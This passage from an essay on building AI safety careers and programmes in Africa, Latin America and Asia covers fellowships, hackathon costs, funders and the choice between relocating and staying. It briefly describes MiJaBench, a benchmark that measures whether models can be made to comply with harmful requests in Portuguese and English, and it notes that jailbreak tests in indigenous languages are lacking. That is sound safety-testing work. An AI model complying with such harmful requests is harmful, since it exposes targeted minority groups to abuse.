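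The ILINA Program is aimed at Africans, most of whom can stay at home, working remotely and sometimes meeting in person. In 2026 its fellows attended weekly seminars from April to June, then spent at least 20 hours a week from August to November on a governance or technical research project. The listing for the Junior Research Fellowship gives the scholarship as $5,000, up from $3,500 two years earlier. ILINA has sought donations to raise the stipend to $12,000, closer to what other AI safety fellowships pay.

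ILINA Program (2024) reported that alumni had joined the research fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance institute, and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, both of which are further training rather than jobs. In its later appeal, the ILINA Program added that alumni had gone on to work at leading AI governance organisations, but it gave no names or numbers. The GovAI places suggest that selectors abroad take ILINA's fellows seriously.

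### India, Vietnam and the Philippines

Asian teams submitted a large share of the hackathon's projects. New Delhi produced 21, more than any other host city, and Bengaluru produced 14. Vietnam's three sites, in Ho Chi Minh City, Hanoi and Da Nang, produced 17 in total, the same number as Colombia.

Only two of New Delhi's projects and two of Bengaluru's reached the top fifth, compared with four of Ho Chi Minh City's 11, one of which earned an honourable mention. Da Nang's only project ranked in the top tenth. There are too few projects to rank the countries, but the Vietnamese teams clearly did well.

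The Bengaluru event shows how a site can draw on an existing community. The event page, Electric Sheep and Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, lists 81 people as going. The organisers invited security researchers, policy specialists and software engineers as well as people already in AI safety, and told the best teams they might be able to continue in Apart's fellowship.

People in Manila can apply for TARA, a 14-week technical course that meets on Saturdays. It teaches the curriculum of ARENA, a well-known training programme for AI safety engineers, to people who cannot move or leave their jobs. A working engineer in Manila can fit it in far more easily than a fellowship in Berkeley. The first round of 2026 accepted about 75 participants across six cities, according to *Yanni Kyriacos's quick takes*. The five cities besides Manila are in Australia, Japan and Singapore, so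 most of the places probably went to people in rich countries.

### What the costs per head leave out

The published figures range from $35 to $20,500 a person, but they pay for very different things.

| Programme | What a participant gets | Published figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon, Mexico | A weekend of research | $35 per attendee | Venues, volunteers' time, Apart's central costs |
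| Hackathon, Bogotá | A weekend of research, with meals | $104 per attendee | Organisers' time, Apart's central costs |
| AISAR, Buenos Aires | Six months, part time | $3,600 stipend | Computing, mentoring and administration |
| ILINA, 2026 | Seminars and a four-month project | $5,000 stipend | Mentoring and administration |
| Cape Town fellowship | Three months with mentors | $20,500 planned budget | Any overspend, mentors' time if unpaid |

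Even the two hackathon cost figures aren't directly comparable. The Bogotá organisers rented a house and gave some participants beds, while the Mexican events had free venues. The Mexican events also relied on 42 organisers, speakers, judges, mentors and volunteers for 65 participants. If they had all charged for their time, the cost would have been much higher than $35.

The Bogotá organiser's six weeks of preparation were unpaid. BAISH budgets $3,000 a month for a senior organiser, and paying the Bogotá organiser half that rate would, by a rough estimate, have raised the cost from $104 to about $170 per attendee. These figures exclude Apart Research's own work. In late 2025, Apart put the cost of a new hackathon at about $12,500 for 300 or more people, or around $40 each.

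These figures can help people plan similar events. An organiser with a free university building can budget for roughly the Mexican cost, and one who has to rent a venue can use Bogotá's as a guide. Funders cannot tell from the figures whether 200 hackathon places do more good than one place in Cape Town. For that, they would need to know how many people from each programme later did useful AI safety work, and how many would have done it anyway.

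The Cape Town programme's stipend is about $730 a week. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* offers £6,000 to £8,000, or about £670 to £890 a week, plus accommodation and travel support. The London programme therefore pays fellows more, but a funder would need Pivotal's full budget to work out how much running a programme in South Africa saves.

### Closures, donors and unpaid organisers

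Two of Latin America's best-known programmes, Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship, have closed, leaving new students with two fewer routes into AI safety. BAISH is growing, but it is only about two years old and may not still exist when today's first-year students graduate.

Most of the money comes from a few foreign donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been the main funder of AI safety field-building in Latin America, with roughly $800,000 across a handful of grants. BAISH lists four grants totaling $60,500, from Coefficient Giving, BlueDot, Kairos and grantmaking.ai. National science councils in the region fund AI research but have no obvious budget for AI safety. If one donor changes its priorities, several groups could lose money at once, much as they did after FTX collapsed. Local universities can also be wary of a group that relies on foreign money, because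 it can seem to serve somebody else's agenda.

Cape Town has a wider mix of funders. The fellowship had support from the Cooperative AI Foundation, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the cloud company Lambda provided computing power. AI Safety South Africa also received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support and a $134,000 research grant from the UK AI Security Institute. Most of these funders are also foreign, but the organisation is less dependent on any one of them.

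Researchers who rely on free access to AI models have a similar problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined the company programmes that African evaluation projects had used, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically. Researchers received access for one project or a fixed amount of credit, then had to apply again. A small group may therefore have to stop work between projects even if it still has staff.

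Often, though, organisers' time is the scarcest resource. The Bogotá organiser concluded that the hours one person could spare in evenings and at weekends had limited the event more than talent or money had. Participants wanted to keep working afterwards, but there was no full-time organiser to support them.

In Buenos Aires, 16 volunteers run BAISH, and its directors have used their own donations to pay a part-time operations lead and some community managers. BAISH's grants covered day-to-day expenses but could not be used for salaries, so it has asked donors for $27,000 to pay a full-time community lead and a part-time operations lead for six months. It has a candidate in mind, but thinks that if the plan failed, the most likely reason would be that it couldn't find the right people.

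## Should you relocate or build at home?

In January 2026, a Latin American reader raised this question on the EA Forum. In *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country*, lamparita (2026) describes wanting to help prevent an AI catastrophe through policy but noticing that many influential jobs require US citizenship, and asks, "Would we need to migrate to the US to make a big impact?"

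Moving to the United States wouldn't open those federal jobs for a long time. A work visa doesn't confer citizenship, and permanent residents usually wait five years before they can apply for it. Someone who left Lima next year could hardly expect a federal job before the mid-2030s. American think tanks, universities and companies would be open much sooner, so someone in policy would be choosing between those and the government jobs they can already get at home as a citizen. Citizenship matters less for technical researchers, for whom access to good mentors is more important.

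### The case for going abroad first

The career guide for people from LMICs favours work on global problems. It recommends building career capital early, choosing among the world's most serious problems, and working on a local problem only with a clear reason. The guide estimates that the best options may do 10 to 100 times as much good as the average one, and the world's most important problem is unlikely to be confined to the reader's own country. Productivity in most fields peaks between 40 and 50, so a 25-year-old has time to train. The guide also warns newcomers against starting local groups too soon, because reading groups are easy to start and many people who feel qualified to run one are not.

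This advice concerns which problem to choose, and only indirectly where to live. AI risk is a global problem whether one works on it in Bengaluru or Berkeley. The guide also makes exceptions for people with unusual local knowledge or contacts, especially in countries as large as India or Brazil, and suggests that government jobs in LMICs may be particularly valuable. According to the EA Forum's *Career advising* page, the guide appeared in December 2022, when newcomers had much less to join at home because neither the Buenos Aires group nor the Cape Town fellowship existed yet.

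One commenter on the guide thought that going abroad first could also help the home country. The commenter had noticed that thriving communities outside the usual hubs often have a few compatriots who went into direct work on a major problem, then advised people at home or helped them set up a national group. This seems plausible, since someone with a job at a known organisation can write references and knows which programmes are worth applying to. But emigrants who lose touch go unnoticed, so the pattern may be weaker than it looks.

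In-person mentoring is the best reason for a technical beginner to relocate. A supervisor in the same office can quickly look at a failed experiment, or talk a fellow out of a bad research question before they spend a month on it. Shared offices also provide motivation and useful contacts, according to *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*. Nobody seems to have compared remote fellows with similar fellows who attended in person, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

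That essay uses the benefits of shared offices to argue for more hubs rather than more migration, because mid-career people often cannot move and a field concentrated in a few cities may fall into groupthink. But its candidates for new hubs are places like Seattle, Dallas and Montreal. It also acknowledges that people who could run a hub well have other valuable things to do, that an office is hard to justify before a city has people to use it, and that drawing people away from the main hubs could do more harm than good. These objections are more serious in Bogotá than in Seattle, because Bogotá has fewer experienced people to fill an office.

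### The case for staying

Anthonio Oladimeji leads AI safety work in Nigeria from Ibadan and builds language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin English. Oladimeji finds that models trained on Western data are often wrong about how West Africans express mental distress or what behaviour they consider appropriate, and considers this a failure of alignment as well as accuracy, because the models have learned somebody else's values. Oladimeji also worries about places with weak regulators, where governments are already adopting AI surveillance and people could gradually lose control over important decisions. African delegations negotiate AI rules at the United Nations with little technical support, which Oladimeji has seen first-hand through an appointment at the ITU, the UN's agency for digital technology.

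The negotiations are a stronger reason to stay than the language work, because a foreign expert cannot take a Nigerian official's seat. A Yoruba speaker can test a model from London, although it is easier to recruit other testers in Ibadan.

Oladimeji estimated that the people doing AI safety work in Africa "can be counted on two hands". A commenter replied with a list of African research groups, and Oladimeji agreed that the field was more active than it looked from outside. The estimate was probably too low, but the field is still small enough that one more capable person makes a bigger difference there than in London.

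Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that governments of Global South countries could affect catastrophic AI risk. Some of these countries could host the computers that train a dangerous model. Some have many of the workers who rate models' answers during training, or developers who could make an openly released model more dangerous. Their governments can also influence international agreements. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report large training runs, make them pause if a model shows worrying abilities, and inspect data centres at random.

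The argument about computers now applies to fewer countries. Abungu and colleagues used 10 megawatts as the minimum size for a data centre that could train the most capable models. In July 2026, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that a country might bargain with an American AI company by offering it a one-gigawatt data centre, which is 100 times larger. India may have sites that large, since Amazon and Microsoft had both announced plans for more than a gigawatt there, but most LMICs will not. Abungu and colleagues also accept that American regulation is probably the main way to control American companies.

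The argument about international agreements applies more widely. In 2001, during the HIV epidemic, African governments and their allies asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to discuss how patents affected access to medicines. That November, WTO members confirmed that governments could license cheaper copies of patented drugs without the owner's consent. In 2003, they allowed countries without drug factories to import such copies. Poor countries changed how the world applied a major treaty even though most of the patent owners were elsewhere.

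Negotiating over AI would be harder than it was in 2001, when these governments wanted an exception that would save their own citizens' lives, because they would now be asking richer countries to restrain those countries' own companies. Many officials in poorer countries also hope AI will speed up development. Abungu and colleagues fear this hope could lead governments to support looser rules, and they want researchers and advocates to explain the risks to those governments.

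*Two ways non-U.S. folks can contribute to AI going well* (January 2026) recommends national policy work, though it acknowledges that Brazil cannot regulate the American AI industry. A country could be the first to endorse a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It could also ban the development of the most advanced systems while allowing everyday uses of AI, and it would give up little if no company there was building them. The essay describes a wargame in which the European Union team proposed a treaty against superintelligence and the American and Chinese teams signed it. But this was one game, and the EU has far more influence than Kenya or Colombia.

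Leicht thinks that giving more countries a say would make reckless decisions less likely, but could not trace the effect step by step. Leicht was talking mainly about places like Japan, South Korea and Europe, which make things that American AI companies need. An adviser in a poorer country should therefore expect to work through coalitions.

People can do some of this work from abroad. When Abungu and Adan wrote their paper, they were affiliated with both the ILINA Program and the University of Cambridge. People can research African governments from Cambridge, but advising a minister from there is much harder.

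### Fit in, build parallel or reshape

The Brazilian researcher who mapped AI safety work in Latin America in 2026 saw people there making one of three choices. Some join labs, fellowships and think tanks in richer countries. Others build parallel institutions and models so that the region depends less on foreign ones. The clearest example is LatamGPT, an open model coordinated from Chile and trained on regional text, though the researcher found no systematic safety tests of it. The researcher preferred the third choice, which is to adapt a method from richer countries to local conditions and produce something the richer countries need too.

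MiJaBench, a safety benchmark from the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil, tests whether models can be made to comply with harmful requests in English and Portuguese, and varies the minority group that each request targets. How often a model refused could change sharply when only the group changed. This work matters outside Brazil because anyone in the world can type a prompt in Portuguese, and models' safeguards are generally weaker in languages with less training data and in text that mixes languages. Fixes made in English often don't carry over.

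Native speakers have an advantage in testing the safety of AI models in their own languages, and much of this work remains to be done. The researcher found no Spanish safety test on the scale of MiJaBench and no test of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) in any indigenous language. But AI companies can also hire native speakers who live in London or California, so the advantage is strongest for people who know which slurs, scams and political rumours are currently circulating locally.

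A more sceptical reader, who works on similar questions in Chile, wrote that people there strongly prefer local projects, usually without a strong case for their impact, and that most of the best opportunities are in the United States, China, Britain and the EU. That is probably right about jobs but less convincing about first projects, because a beginner in Santiago can produce a useful Spanish-language test long before anyone offers them a job abroad.

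### Who teaches the next group?

If everyone who becomes good at AI safety leaves, later students have nobody at home to learn from. The oldest Latin American project on the map began in 2022, and the training still mostly sends people abroad. Few senior people work on these projects, so each departure gives the next student another reason to leave.

*Impact-oriented Migration* considers a skilled professional who moves from the United States to Lusaka. The newcomer would almost certainly fill a job that would otherwise stay empty, and would train colleagues. If so, Lusaka loses that work and training when one of its own experts leaves. This is a thought experiment, but economists have studied what happens in practice.

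In many lower-income and smaller countries, 10% to 50% of highly skilled people such as scientists and engineers emigrate (*Brain drain or brain gain?*, Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025). But emigration can also increase skills at home, partly because the chance of a job abroad encourages people to study and many of them never leave. Some emigrants come back, and others send money that helps to educate children or start businesses (*Brain Drain?*, UC San Diego). Much of the evidence comes from visa lotteries and sudden policy changes, which let economists compare otherwise similar groups, and it is much better than any evidence about AI safety.

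The benefits may still be smaller in AI safety. More demand for training helps a country only if someone there can provide it. A country with good engineering schools can train more engineers than it loses, but if a city's only experienced AI safety researcher leaves, nobody with that experience is left to teach students. *Brain drain or brain gain?*, from the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research, calls for more training infrastructure and fewer barriers to return, both of which AI safety needs in most LMICs.

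### Ways that local work can go wrong

Araujo warned that careless local work could do lasting damage. An official who meets unprepared campaigners may dismiss AI safety as amateurish and listen to other groups with views on AI instead. Araujo advised newcomers to start by teaching a small group, ask experienced people for criticism early, and approach powerful decision-makers only after building a good record.

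Araujo also saw a case for moving faster, because public interest might fade and the first groups to speak might set the terms of the debate. A parliament about to vote on an AI bill won't wait for a student group to gain experience. The warning is a good reason for a 20-year-old not to lobby the minister, but it applies much less to an experienced lawyer who already drafts the minister's regulations.

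Araujo also worried that safety programmes might supply staff for work that makes AI more powerful. Araujo had met people who accepted the arguments for AI safety, left an LMIC for a fellowship and ended up doing such work at AI labs. A commenter replied that this mattered less now that AI was advancing rapidly anyway. Araujo agreed, but didn't think the risk had gone. Araujo's examples are anecdotes, and the line between safety and capabilities research is often unclear. But they are about people who emigrated, so they count against relocating at least as much as against building at home. A fellow in Berkeley meets more recruiters from AI companies than one at home, and an employee whose visa depends on the company will find it harder to resign if the work changes.

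Araujo also doubted whether local programmes had much counterfactual impact, because the most talented people might have found international opportunities anyway. Some would, but visas, money and family obligations stop other talented people. The same doubt applies to the impact of people who move abroad. MATS has so many applicants that another good candidate can probably replace a fellow who withdraws. If the only organiser in a city leaves, there may be no replacement.

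Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object more fundamentally that talk of future catastrophe takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms. They are right that a government lawyer who spends a month on rules for training runs can't spend it on police surveillance or the working conditions of data labellers. The Brazilian researcher replies that the two sets of concerns can overlap. Even if AI never seizes power suddenly, it might gradually make people's participation in the economy and government unnecessary, which resembles the long-standing Latin American worry about dependence on foreign powers. Some projects address both concerns. MiJaBench, for example, studies both current harm to minorities and a general weakness in safeguards. But not every project does, so people still have to choose how to spend their time.

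### Leaving for a while, or working from home

A temporary move offers much of the mentoring of a permanent one, with less of the loss. Ten weeks at a fellowship may be enough to finish a project and earn a good reference. Coming back is easier for someone who has arranged unpaid leave, a university place or a remote contract before going. Without one of these, a returning technical researcher may find no local job in the field and move away again.

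People who stay abroad can still help by supervising theses over video, commenting on applications or introducing local groups to funders. Araujo, for example, worked on a Brazilian talent programme and now works for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

Remote work keeps an experienced person in the city, if an employer will hire there. Technical governance research, such as studying how to verify that companies obey limits on AI training, is well suited to remote work. *Two ways non-U.S. folks can contribute to AI going well* notes that people can do this research almost anywhere, and points to a 2026 fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley that allowed remote participation. A researcher who spends every day on calls to California does little for local students, but even one evening a week with them would help.

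### A machine-learning graduate in Bogotá

Camila is a hypothetical 24-year-old who has a machine-learning degree and good English, and works for a payments company in Bogotá. She gives her parents a third of her salary. She has been to one AI safety hackathon and has no publications.

She should aim to train abroad, but start at home. Her best first project may be a small Spanish version of MiJaBench. She could write 200 harmful requests in Colombian Spanish, vary only the group each one targets, and compare how often several models refuse. She could then repeat the test in English to see whether any gap comes from the language. Two friends could check the wording and judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. This would take a few months of evenings and give her something to show a mentor.

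She needs a mentor before then, because a flawed test could waste those months. *LANAIS Latin American Network for AI Safety Kick-off* announced a regional network with a map of organisations and career guidance for Latin Americans, which would be a sensible place to look. She could also meet a few people from the hackathon every fortnight to reproduce published experiments, the kind of modest start Araujo recommended. If she left, the group would end without much harm.

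If a funded fellowship abroad accepts her, she should probably go, because few people in Bogotá could supervise her full time and her payments job teaches her little about AI safety. She should ask for unpaid leave and check that the stipend covers her parents' share as well as her own costs. A permanent job offer afterwards would need more thought. If it is a safety job with a strong team, a few more years abroad could make her one of the senior people Colombia lacks. If the job is mainly to make a company's models more capable, she should turn it down, even if the recruiter calls it alignment work.

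If nobody accepts her in the first year, she should keep her job, publish the test and apply again, including to remote programmes. Resigning to run a local group full time would be a mistake unless she had a salary and an experienced adviser.

### A government lawyer in Nairobi

Wanjiru is invented too. She is 36, has two children, and has spent nine years as a government lawyer in Nairobi. She drafts technology regulations and sometimes prepares Kenya's delegates for international meetings. She became interested in AI safety last year.

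Wanjiru should stay in Kenya, at least for now. In Washington she would start again as a junior researcher without citizenship and give up access that most think-tank staff there would envy. According to the Latin American map, Kenya is the only Global South member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, so her government can discuss the most advanced systems with richer countries through at least that network. One commenter on the LMIC career guide was surprised that its main paths did not include policy work, and Wanjiru's case is an example of why they should.

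She knows the law much better than she knows AI. Before she proposes anything, she could spend three months on an online governance course and ask two specialists to criticise a short memo. ILINA's seminars would suit her, but she could hardly manage the research part of its fellowship alongside her job and children. She would also need to check whether civil service rules let her accept a stipend.

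Her first proposal should be small enough that a new minister would be likely to keep it. She could draft a clause requiring large data centres to report who rents their computing power and for what kind of training. Kenya may not yet have a facility big enough to matter, so the clause would burden few companies now and would be easier to pass than after one arrives. She could also write a two-page brief for the next international meeting and share it with counterparts in other African governments, since Kenya has little influence alone. If her colleagues care more about data labellers' pay or police surveillance, she should take that seriously. Those problems affect Kenyans now, and helping with them would also give colleagues a reason to read her memo on training runs.

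A three-month fellowship abroad could be useful in a year or two if her ministry kept her post open. She should think about a longer move if the ministry transfers her to unrelated work, or if two years of memos have had no effect.
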